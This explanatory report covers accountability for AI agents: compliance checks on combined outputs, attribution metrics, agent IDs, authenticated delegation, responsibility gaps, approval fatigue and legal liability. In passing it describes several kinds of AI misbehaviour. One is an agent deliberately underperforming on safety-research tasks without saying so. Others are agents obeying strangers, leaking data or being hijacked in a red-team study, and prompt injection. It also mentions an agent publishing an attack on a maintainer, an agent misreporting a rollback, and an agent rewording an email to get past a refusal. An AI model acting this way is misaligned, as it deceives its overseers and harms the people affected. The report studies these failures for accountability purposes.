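A set of agents can pass every check on its individual members and still break a rule about their combined results. Three researchers at the bank Santander, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, prove this with an example about lending. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one group has short credit histories, so the bank's estimates for it are less certain. Each agent lowers its estimate according to the uncertainty:

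adjusted score = estimate − λ × uncertainty + noise

Here λ is the agent's level of caution. The agent approves any applicant whose adjusted score reaches a threshold. The check tests whether each agent gives the same decision to two applicants with the same adjusted score and circumstances, and every agent always passes.

Suppose the estimates in both groups are normally distributed, with a mean of 650 and a standard deviation of 50. The agents subtract 10 points for a long credit history and 40 for a short one, and the threshold is 620. If we ignore the noise, they approve about 66% of applicants with long histories and 42% of those with short ones. If the bank's policy allows a gap of at most ten percentage points, the bank has violated it even though no agent failed its check.

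The proof does not require several agents. One agent using the same formula would produce the same gap, and a check on its approval rates would reveal it. The example therefore shows that a check on individual decisions can miss a pattern, which is a more modest point than the title suggests. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call the result deliberately modest and say that the example does not prove anything general about strategic behaviour among agents.

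Another type of failure depends more clearly on combination, because permissions that are valid separately can add up to an unauthorised chain of actions. Suppose one agent may read customer files but not send email, and another may send email but not read the files. The first passes a summary to the second, which sends it to an outsider. If each agent was allowed to do its part, checking their permissions separately would reveal no fault, but the company may have broken its rule against sending customer data outside. To detect this, the auditor needs a record of what passed between the agents.

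Rules about combined results often apply to the organisation. Under US fair-lending law, as de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe it, the bank's pattern of outcomes matters as well as the intention behind any component. The assessor must therefore judge the bank's compliance over some period, and needs records showing which group each applicant belonged to. Without those records, the assessor cannot determine whether the bank complied, even with a perfect log of every decision.

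The researchers suggest monitoring the whole population of agents with an index that compares its observed behaviour with what the bank expected:

M₂ = 1 − D_JS(observed, expected) / log 2

D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. The index is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they do not overlap. It needs careful calibration because it would fall only to about 0.98 if the bank expected to approve 60% of applicants and approved 42%. It measures departure from expectations, so it would stay close to 1 if the bank's expected pattern already contained the unfair gap. In one simulation built for the purpose, this kind of monitoring gave an earlier warning than waiting for a prohibited outcome, but the paper does not claim that it works in a real bank.

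### A violation that shows up only across many runs

Suppose a company gives its agent two matched sets of coding tasks, one described as safety research and the other not. On average, the agent completes 10% of the graded items in the first set and 16% in the second, and its reports do not mention any difference in effort.

If the company required the agent to work equally hard on both kinds of task, a single failed item would be very weak evidence that the agent had broken the rule. At these rates, the agent would fail 90% of safety items and 84% of other items, so failure is only 1.07 times as likely on a safety item. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need roughly 490 items of each kind, assuming independent results. It would also have to record how each task was framed and make sure the two sets were equally hard.

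Even then, the company would not know which failures the framing caused. The agent would fail about 90 of every 100 safety items, and about six of those would be extra failures caused by the framing. The company could conclude that the agent had broken the rule over the whole set, but for most individual failures it could not tell whether the agent had broken it. An exception would be a transcript in which the agent visibly abandoned a solution that worked.

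## Connecting an agent to the person or organisation behind it

A company that finds a violation in its own logs knows whose agent it was. The recipient of the disclosed email has no logs, only a sender's address, a time and perhaps a name in the signature. Other outsiders may have only an account number or an API key, a string of characters that a program uses to access a service. Outsiders have to identify the agent's principal from these details before they can complain to anyone.

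If the email address ends in the company's domain, the recipient can easily identify the company, but the company still has to work out which agent and which employee were involved. If the address belongs to a free mail provider, the recipient may not be able to identify even the company.

### Shared accounts and sub-agents

Suppose forty employees can give tasks to a company's agents, and all the agents send email from one account. The mail server's log records which account sent each email, but not which agent sent it or which employee assigned the task. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US standards agency, warns that sharing credentials creates "accountability gaps". An API key does not prove who is using it, because any person or program that obtains the key can use it.

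Another common shortcut is to let an agent work under an employee's own login. This can be worse than a shared account, because the log then shows the employee as the sender of an email they may never have seen. The employee has no way to prove that the agent sent it, and could also blame the agent for an email they sent themselves.

An agent may also start other agents to do part of its work. If it passes its own key to a sub-agent, outside services can't tell the two apart. If the sub-agent has its own key and nobody recorded which agent started it, investigators can't trace its actions back to the first agent or to the person or organisation behind it.

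Connecting an agent to whoever is behind it is hard partly because the usual tools were designed for people. OAuth 2.0 is the protocol that lets someone allow a calendar app to read their airline bookings. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, it assumes that a person consents at the time and that authority passes only once, from one application to one service. Developers who use it unchanged end up letting agents reuse the user's credentials or giving agents broad, permanent keys.

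### Attribution completeness and chain depth

Nian and colleagues define two metrics for how much of this trail survives. Each action has a responsibility chain, which runs from whatever carried out the action back to the principal. Suppose the employee gives the task to a main agent, which starts a sub-agent to send the email. The sub-agent calls the email tool, and the tool calls the mail service. The chain then has five members, and the auditor gets credit only for those before the first gap:

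| Missing from the log | Chain the auditor recovers | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Mail service, email tool, sub-agent, main agent, employee | 5 |
| Employee | Mail service, email tool, sub-agent, main agent | 4 |
| Main agent | Mail service, email tool, sub-agent | 3 |
| Sub-agent | Mail service, email tool | 2 |
| Email tool | Mail service | 1 |

Attribution completeness is the share of policy-relevant actions whose whole chain the auditor can recover. Attribution chain depth is the average length of the recovered part. Suppose a run has four such actions. The main agent makes two database queries itself, each with a chain of four (database, query tool, main agent, employee), and the log preserves both chains. The sub-agent sends two emails, and the log does not show which agent started it:

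attribution completeness = 2 / 4 = 0.50

chain depth = (4 + 4 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 3.5

The depth means little without the true average, which is 4.5 here. A simpler agent whose chains had three members each would score only 3.0, even though its log identified all of them. Depth also falls least when the missing member is the employee, who may be the person the recipient most needs to find. A company that uses these metrics should therefore also list who is missing.

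Ignoring everything beyond the first gap can be too strict. If the log shows that only one employee was using the agents that morning, an auditor can reasonably infer who gave the task even if the main agent is missing from the record. Sometimes there is no single chain, such as when one agent finds the customer's address and another writes it into the email. In that case, Nian and colleagues propose that the auditor recover a network of all the components that influenced the action.

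### Identifiers for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one run. The identifier would be similar to the tail number that links an aircraft to its maintenance and incident history. The model's name is not enough, because two instances of the same model can behave differently if they have different instructions or if an attacker has hijacked one of them. An earlier paper, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and other colleagues, 2024), suggested agent identifiers as a way to link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer.

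An ID in this proposal consists of a unique identifier and attributes, which might include the deployer's name, the system's documentation, past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this agent or that it created. In the email case, the company's software could put the ID in the message's header. The recipient could quote it in a complaint, and the company could look up the run without telling the recipient which employee was involved.

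The links between agents are meant to help investigators trace misuse through sub-agents to the user responsible. In a hypothetical case, a user has an agent make scam phone calls, and the agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps with different companies. The telephone service stores each calling agent's ID with the record of the call. When victims complain, investigators follow the IDs from the sub-agents to the original agent and then, with the deployers' help, to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that investigators might get the same result by tracing internet addresses, in which case the IDs would mainly save time.

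The recipient can rely on an ID only if nobody altered it in transit, its claimed author issued it, and it belongs to the agent that sent the message. Encryption and digital signatures deal with the first two. They don't stop a scammer from copying a valid ID out of a company's email and attaching it to another message, so the ID also has to be cryptographically bound to the particular message. Even then, the recipient has to trust whoever issued it. Chan and colleagues think that an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation, because a forged ID could lead to accusations against someone who lacks the expertise to contest it.

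### Authenticated delegation, step by step

An ID can show which agent is making a request without showing that anyone authorised it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, add the authorisation. They build on OAuth 2.0 and on OpenID Connect, an extension in which a provider, such as Google or a company's own login system, vouches for who a user is. When the agent in the running example queries the outside service, it would work like this:

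1. The employee logs in to the provider, which issues a signed ID token containing information about the employee.
2. The employee registers the agent with the provider, or software does so automatically. The agent now has an agent-ID token with its unique identifier and perhaps a description of its capabilities and limits.
3. The employee signs a delegation token, which authorises this agent to act for this employee. It refers to the other two tokens (for example, by their hashes), states what the agent may do, and includes an expiry time or a way to revoke it.
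4. The agent presents these credentials to the outside service.
5. The service checks the employee's signature, verifies the other two tokens with the provider, and checks that the delegation is still in force and covers the request. It then grants access.

The delegation token can also contain an address for audit logs, so that the service can record what the agent did. This is optional, and a service could check everything correctly without storing anything. For a later audit, the company and the service would both need to keep the tokens, or at least their hashes, with the request and the result of the check.

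South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as particular files. They recommend relying mainly on machine-readable resource limits, because ordinary software can enforce these even if someone has tricked the model. The employee could write the limits in plain language, have a model translate them, and check the translation before approving it. South and colleagues acknowledge that people may miss errors in the translation, especially when the rules are long.

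Such limits could have kept the agent out of other customers' files, but they would not have stopped it from taking private data from a file it was allowed to read and putting it in an email it was allowed to send. The outside service would know whose agent had called it, but the recipient of an ordinary email takes no part in this exchange and would still have to ask the company.

### What has been built since

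The framework is easiest to apply when one agent contacts one service. *AI Identity* reports that when agent A delegates to agent B, which delegates to agent C, no production-ready standard lets every service in the chain trace the authority back to a person. South and colleagues suggest that the second agent restate the first agent's limits in its own terms, have the first agent or the user approve the restatement, and return a receipt for what it did. This works only if the second agent's software carries out these steps.

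Several proposals address longer chains of delegation. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) specifies how to represent and validate these chains within OpenID Connect. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification meant to carry authorisation along a chain of people and agents and narrow it at each step. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours identifiers that agents' owners can generate cryptographically without a central provider.

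Companies have started to sell or release parts of this. Jadhav's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform combines software controls with optional hardware monitoring of agents' identity, authority and access. Large organisations may still be some way behind. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that the US government had no unified system across agencies for identifying AI agents.

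NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the US government's main effort to set common rules. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, launched the initiative in February 2026. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research on how to authenticate them. Its guidelines will be voluntary.

NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has a related project on identity. It began with the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and in October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The project is still at the planning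 stage. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI") lists a summary of the comments but no draft project description.

Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains that the planned demonstration concerns agents in enterprise settings. Identification is easiest there because a company can give each of its own agents an account and a key. NIST admits that consumers' agents are harder to identify. A business has little or no control over how a consumer's agent identifies itself, and may not be able to tell it from a human if the user has shared a password with it.

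### Permission is not causation

Suppose all the credentials are valid, and the outside service's log shows that the employee's agent requested a customer's record. The agent was allowed to make the request, but this does not show that the employee wanted it to. At least four histories fit the same credentials:

- The employee asked for the record.
- The agent misunderstood the task.
- Someone planted an instruction in a document that the agent read.
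- Someone stole the credentials and made the request without the agent.

Nian and colleagues draw the same distinction between who may act, which authenticated delegation addresses, and who caused an outcome, which remains largely an open problem when it has to be traced through several agents.

Better credentials help mainly against token theft. Some protocols require the caller to prove that it holds a secret key as well as the token, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. An auditor can't distinguish the other three histories without the employee's instructions and the text the agent read, which no credential contains.

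A person's approval of a specific request would be better evidence of what they wanted than a delegation they signed that morning. But people who are asked too often learn to click "allow" without reading, which NIST calls consent fatigue. If an employee has already approved 200 requests in an hour, their next approval is weak evidence that they considered the request.

### Agents that obeyed strangers

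An agent can also act on instructions from someone who has no authority over it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a live laboratory setting, where twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using six agents and trying to make them misbehave.

The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework. Four used Kimi K2.5 as their model, and the other two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, stored memory, an email account and access to a Discord chat server. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own operating instructions. Each had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions, but other people could also write to the agent by chat or email.

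Shapira and colleagues describe eleven case studies of failure. Agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, which sometimes gave those people access they should not have had. In one case study, someone posed as an agent's owner. Others include disclosures of sensitive information and a partial takeover of an agent's system. The agents also resisted some attempts to misuse them, for example by refusing to help with email spoofing.

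The study was exploratory and does not estimate how often such failures occur. The participants were trying to cause them, and the agents had far broader permissions than a careful company would allow. The study does show that these failures can happen with capable models, so an agent's credentials don't reliably identify who instructed it. If a stranger tells an agent to forward a file and the agent complies, its credentials lead back to an owner who never gave the instruction. The auditor needs a record of the account number, not just the display name, of whoever sent each message to the agent, because anyone can copy the owner's display name.

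Shapira and colleagues use "responsibility" only for people and institutions, and they leave open who bears it in these cases. The stranger gave the instruction, the owner chose the permissions, and the provider trained the model that accepted a stranger's request. Tracing the agent to its owner would identify only one of these parties. The owner might then be the only one the victim can find, but that is not a good reason to hold only the owner responsible.

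### Anonymous operators and privacy

In February 2026, an agent whose operator was unknown at the time published an attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The victim of such a public attack can read everything the agent published, but may have no one to ask for a correction and no way to learn whether a person wanted the attack.

An agent ID helps in such a case only if somebody attached one. Many people run agents on their own computers, with no deployer to issue an ID. If the agent uses a commercial model, the model's provider may know who pays for it, but a person who runs a downloaded model has no such provider. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service that would issue IDs to self-run agents, much as Let's Encrypt issues security certificates to websites, so that these agents could use services that require an ID. But if the issuing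 service didn't check who applied, an ID would show only that two posts came from the same agent, and the operator could discard it after the first complaint.

Requiring proof of identity from every operator would make more of them traceable, but it would considerably reduce the privacy of everyone else. People can have good reasons not to give their name when they use an agent, for example to ask about an illness or find help leaving a violent partner. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could follow an agent's ID from site to site, as they follow people with cookies, and that governments could force deployers to reveal who is behind it. In South and colleagues' design, the login provider could track which services an agent contacts. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

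Some designs reduce these risks. The agent could show only a pseudonym, while its deployer keeps the user's name and discloses it under a court order. This protects users from most outsiders, but not from a deployer with poor security. The agent could also use a different pseudonym with each service, so that services could not combine their records. But then ten victims on ten services would not discover that the same agent had harmed them all.

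A personhood credential shows that a real and unique person is behind an agent without revealing who that person is. A website could use one to ban somebody who kept starting abusive agents. But the victim of an attack still could not obtain compensation from that person.

It seems reasonable to demand more identification as the possible harm grows. Chan and colleagues would start with large payments and contact with humans, and would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps with limits on how much they can do. The case is strong for payments because financial institutions already identify their customers. Such a rule would also cover the email agent, and the company has no good reason to hide that it owns the agent.

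Rules for publishing are harder to design. Requiring every agent to have a traceable operator before it posts anything might have helped the matplotlib maintainer, but it would also expose people who use agents to publish criticism of an employer or a government. Operators could also easily evade the rule by having the agent write the attack and then posting it themselves from an ordinary anonymous account. A more modest rule would require the website to keep enough information to contact the operator and pass on complaints, and to reveal the operator's identity only if a court orders it.

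## Moral responsibility when no one chose the outcome

Suppose an auditor has traced the disclosed email to a company, an employee and the manager who approved it, and none of them wanted a customer's address to reach a stranger. Tracing the email to them doesn't show that any of them deserves blame. Philosophers usually hold that people deserve blame only if they had control, meaning they could have acted differently, and knew the relevant facts. A manager whose "refuse" button did nothing would lack control, and one whose screen hid half the email would lack knowledge. Ignorance is not always an excuse, though, because we also blame people who could easily have found out and didn't.

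### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody meets these conditions. The argument has five premises:

1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not sufficiently control.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual specifies what the machine does, so an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible.
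3. A learning machine changes its behaviour as it works, in response to surroundings that its maker cannot foresee, so no manual can specify what it will do.
4. People often cannot supervise it either, because it works too fast, has more information than they do, or operates where no expert is available.
5. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

If all five are true, nobody can justly blame the maker or the operator for a growing class of machine actions. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost. The maker may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

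The third premise fits today's agents imperfectly. The language model inside an agent usually stays the same between runs, and the agent's behaviour varies mostly because its instructions, documents and tool results do. This still makes the behaviour hard enough to predict for the argument to hold. The fourth and fifth premises look weaker in the email case, because a manager reviewed the email and a person could have written it.

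### Control and knowledge in the email case

| Party | Control | Knowledge | When blame would be fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the model, but chose neither the task nor the data | Knew that models sometimes disclose private data | If it ignored or hid tests that showed an unusual problem |
| Deployer | Chose the agent's permissions, the checks and the approver's workload | Could have tested the agent with its own tools | If it gave the agent files that the task did not need, or ignored earlier complaints |
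| User | Wrote the task, and could have written the email | Knew the purpose of the email, perhaps not which files the agent would read | If the instructions invited the disclosure |
| Approver | Could refuse | Knew what the screen showed, if there was time to read it | If the address was in plain view and there was time to read it |

Nobody listed in the table knew that this email would disclose this address. Each may still be to blame for an earlier decision, and the deployer made most of the decisions that limited what the others could do.

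### Choosing to use an unpredictable machine

Some people think there is no responsibility gap. A company that deploys an agent knows that it cannot predict every action, but it can foresee that an agent with access to every customer's file will sometimes disclose something, even if it cannot foresee the particular disclosure. The company also chooses how much the agent may do alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers can set an agent's autonomy deliberately, separately from its capabilities. For example, the same model could draft messages for an employee to send instead of sending them itself.

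Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, where he says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers. But the blame is then for the decision to sell or deploy, which may have been reasonable. If the company tested the agent carefully, restricted its access and still had bad luck, nobody did anything wrong, so the reply makes the responsibility gap much smaller but does not close it.

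Simpson and Müller accept that some responsibility gap remains but deny that it matters. They argue, as summarised in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021), that we tolerate the occasional bridge collapse when everyone took reasonable precautions, and can tolerate similar failures from AI if it lowers the total risk, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming what it needs to prove, because the dispute is about whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI, as engineers have for bridges. Their objection still applies to email agents, for which there is guidance but little settled practice.

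A company can also assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. Cranefield and Oren describe a chart managers use for this. Several people may work on an activity, but exactly one is accountable for it and has the authority to say yes or no. For example, the head of customer service could be accountable for every email the agent sends. That person would have to answer the complaint even if blameless. They would also deserve ordinary blame if they neglected the job, for example by never reading complaints.

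Making someone accountable for an agent is fair only if the job gives them enough power over it. Cranefield and Oren cite principles for software agents under which a party must know a role's powers before taking it on, and is responsible only for goals it has explicitly accepted. The same principles would protect a junior employee if the company named them as accountable for an agent but did not let them change its permissions.

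### Gaps of different kinds

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias describes only one of four gaps:

- Culpability: nobody is legitimately to blame for the harm.
- Moral accountability: people cannot explain their own decisions to each other, as when a doctor cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that software produced.
- Public accountability: citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the software and will not disclose how it works.
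- Active responsibility: the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it.

One gap can exist without the others. A manager who says "the agent wrote it and it looked fine" may clearly be to blame and still be unable to explain why the email contained an address. An engineer who connects the agent to the whole customer database, believing that privacy is somebody else's job, creates a gap in active responsibility before any harm occurs. Better logs would help the manager explain the email but would not change the engineer's belief. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore doubt that any one technical or legal tool can close all four gaps. They propose designing organisations and software together so that both stay responsive to the relevant human reasons and abilities, though they only sketch how.

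### Many hands

Gaps in blame existed before machine learning. In the "problem of many hands", an organisation causes harm although no individual in it did enough, or knew enough, to deserve the blame. Suppose the engineer gave the agent access to every file, expecting an automatic check to stop disclosures. The person who wrote the check let doubtful cases through, expecting a manager to read them, and the manager assumed that anything on the approval page had already passed the check. Each assumption was reasonable, but together they meant that nobody checked whether the agent was disclosing an address. Someone senior should have had the job of examining how the safeguards fitted together. If nobody did, the company's leaders can be held responsible for that omission.

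The problem is worse when several agents interact. Shapira and colleagues note that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility may become "so diffuse as to lose its bite". Shapira and colleagues ask builders and deployers to state, at a minimum, what human oversight exists and what it can plausibly achieve.

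Ordinary people still seem to hold someone responsible when no one chose the outcome. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants held developers causally responsible even when they thought the AI had played the leading part. They judged a developer who ignored safety tests for profit much like one who never ran any. But when the researchers added a developer to the story, participants rated the human user's part lower, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. These results show how people assign blame, but people may be wrong to assign it this way, since the user did the same thing in both versions.

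### The approver as a crumple zone

People can also wrongly assign responsibility to one person who had limited control over an automated system, as Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones*. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (quoted by EPIC). Memex's newspaper column *Moral crumple zones* lists the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Air France pilots and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car as examples.

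The manager who approved the email is an obvious candidate for blame, because the log contains the manager's name and the time of approval. Whether that blame would be fair depends partly on how much control a reviewer really has.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action spent about eight seconds on each and approved 40% of the excessive ones. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, such as the 88% who allowed an unrequested call to the airport, which many may have welcomed. Excluding that call, participants approved 32% of the excessive actions, which included reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet. They saw plain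 descriptions, received few requests, and reported a high degree of control.

Another group in Yan's study wrote rules in advance, but chose "ask me" for 81% of them. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, so the rules did not make them stricter.

People appear to miss far more dangerous commands as a session gets longer. Hyrax reports tests by Anthropic in which people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison, since it was making automatic review the default in its coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of requests. Most requests are probably safe, so that figure alone does not show carelessness.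 According to Hyrax, the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention when they review a whole plan.

Some reviewers admit that they don't read permission requests carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about these requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

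Reading an approval request carefully does not help if the request leaves out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative (a few had both problems). For example, a request to run a setup script shows the script's name but not the commands inside it.

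Now suppose the manager receives 200 requests an hour, or one every 18 seconds. The manager might catch only about 5% of bad emails, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught bad commands late in a session. The real rate for emails could be quite different, but a company that sets this workload without measuring the rate has no good reason to think it has a safeguard. Most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the process, because the approval requirement exposes the manager to blame without giving the manager much control.

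The manager may still be partly to blame, because people who approve emails unread know that they aren't reading them. A manager who kept quiet for months shares the blame if the company would have listened, but a manager whose warnings the company ignored does not. If this was the only request that morning and the address was in the first line, the manager had real control, and "crumple zone" is the wrong description.

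To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs to know how many requests the manager handled that hour, how long this request was open, what the page showed, and how often the manager had ever refused. The company could also mix in test emails that ought to be refused and count how many the manager catches. The company should look for deliberate pressure too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attackers who wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

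### Whether the agent can bear responsibility

There are several philosophical arguments against blaming the agent when no one chose the outcome. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that language models cannot be morally responsible because they lack "commitment-bearing agency", which requires authorship and free will. People can judge a model's output as right or wrong even if the model is not a proper target of blame.

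In *Limits of Autonomy*, Bryson (2026) argues instead that responsibility is something moral agents assign to each other to uphold their society, and that it implies they are peers. Parrots have their own societies and take part in human households, but they will never take part in human law. This argument does not depend on what happens inside a model, so a more capable model would not refute it, but it leaves open whether a society could someday decide to treat agents as peers. In the email case, the practical objection is enough, because blaming the agent would neither compensate the customer nor direct them to anyone who could change the company's process.

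### A formal test of intention

Whether an agent was aiming at an outcome can matter even if nobody can blame it. An agent that pursued disclosure has a different fault from one that overlooked an address. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis, proposes a way to measure the difference. At any point in a run, let P_max be the highest chance of reaching the outcome that any permitted way of behaving would give, P_min the lowest, and P_agent the chance given how this agent behaves. Then:

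agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Agency measures how much the agent could affect the outcome. The quotient is 1 if the agent behaves as though it wanted the outcome as much as possible, and 0 if it does all it can to avoid it. For a whole run, the method averages the agency and takes an average of the quotients weighted by agency. With invented numbers for the email:

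| Point in the run | P_min | P_agent | P_max | Agency | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the draft | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| After approval | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

average agency = (0.98 + 0.05) / 2 ≈ 0.52

weighted quotient = (0.98 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.80) / (0.98 + 0.05) ≈ 0.32

The high quotient after approval carries little weight because the agent could change almost nothing by then. In Cano Córdoba's example, average agency must be at least 0.5, a quotient of 0.75 or more is evidence of intention, and a quotient of 0.25 or less is evidence against it. The email agent's quotient falls between those two thresholds, so the test is inconclusive.

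The thesis tests the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the view. Cano Córdoba had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. The recorded run gave a quotient of 0.73 but an agency of only 0.18, which was too low for a verdict. The method then generated similar runs with changes such as a drier road or no truck. With a total of 21 runs, agency rose to 0.50 and the quotient to 0.84, which counted as evidence of intention. A cautious car scored 0.14. A reckless car, which ignored pedestrians, scored about 0.53 after 100 runs, and the method still gave no verdict.

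The reckless car is the most relevant comparison for deployed agents, which probably disclose data through carelessness far more often than intentionally. The test also cannot distinguish an agent's aim from a side effect. An agent told to send customers their complete files would score close to 1 for disclosing addresses, whatever it was trying to achieve. Cano Córdoba claims to measure only evidence of intention, because the method does not model an agent's beliefs.

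The method also needs a full model of the surroundings. The street had about 120,000 possible states, but nobody could list all the possible states of a company's databases and mail system. An auditor could still vary the circumstances by running the agent many times in a copy of the system, with and without the refusal, and comparing how often it discloses the address.

### Agents that give and demand accounts

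Cranefield and Oren want agents to take part in accountability by giving accounts and demanding them from other agents. In their fictional example, a robot delivers supplies hours late after an earthquake. Its human operator learns that the robot had made way for a rescue robot and then met an obstacle missing from its map. It had not requested a new map because its rules allowed this only when the current map was at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator reduces the limit to one hour and postpones the mapping drones' maintenance so that they can fly more often.

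Days later, several drones stop working, and the operator's supervisor finds that the operator had not consulted a technician about the maintenance. Questioning the robot improved a rule without anyone having to blame it, and the later failure was traced to a person's decision.

Unlike the robots in the story, language models may not report their rules accurately. Replit's coding agent, for example, made a false statement about the rollback. Cranefield and Oren also expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals it must answer for, in order to avoid sanctions, but it is unclear whether language models do this. A more immediately useful suggestion is that agents should decide during a task what to store in case someone later asks for an account. An email agent could save the refusal and the reason for it, provided other software keeps a separate record.

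### What talk of autonomy can hide

Saying that "the agent decided" to disclose an address can distract from the people who gave it the address and let it send email. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci avoid the term "autonomous systems" partly because it may draw attention away from other ethical problems. Even Matthias writes that designers gradually transfer control to the machine, which is itself an action by the designers.

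Incident reports should still describe what agents do. A report has to state that the agent reworded the email, or readers might think the manager did. But it should also identify who allowed the agent to try again after a refusal.

An AI agent published an attack on the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh after he rejected its code. At first, no person seemed to be behind the harm. According to Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026), the human responsible for the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously. Shambaugh's difficulty was therefore at least partly that a responsible person would not give a name, which differs from the problem Matthias describes.

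### Repair when nobody is to blame

Some harm will still be nobody's fault. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle is lost in a hole. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the cost through taxes and insurance, as it does for other accidents. An agent's email could go wrong in a similar way. The company may have restricted the agent's access and the manager may have read every word, but neither could have known that a customer's business had the same name as her house.

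The customer has still lost her privacy. Of the four remedies that Cranefield and Oren list (correcting the failure, compensation, sanctions and a guarantee against repetition), only sanctions clearly presuppose that someone did wrong. The company can offer the other three without admitting fault. It should bear the cost because it chose to use the agent, profits from it, and can insure itself more easily than the customer can. Whether it has to pay depends on the law, which sometimes imposes liability without fault.

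## Legal liability for what an agent does

The customer whose address the email disclosed may want compensation whether or not anyone deserves blame. She needs a legal rule that makes someone liable, proof of the facts that the rule requires, and a person or company to sue, since an AI agent has no money and cannot appear in court. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects US courts to apply existing doctrines to such cases, but says it is unsettled who is responsible.

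### Contract

Someone suing for breach of contract must prove an agreement, a breach, and a loss that the breach caused. If the company promised in its terms to keep customers' details confidential, the customer doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. She can't bring this claim against the model's developer or the maker of the database tool, because neither promised her anything.

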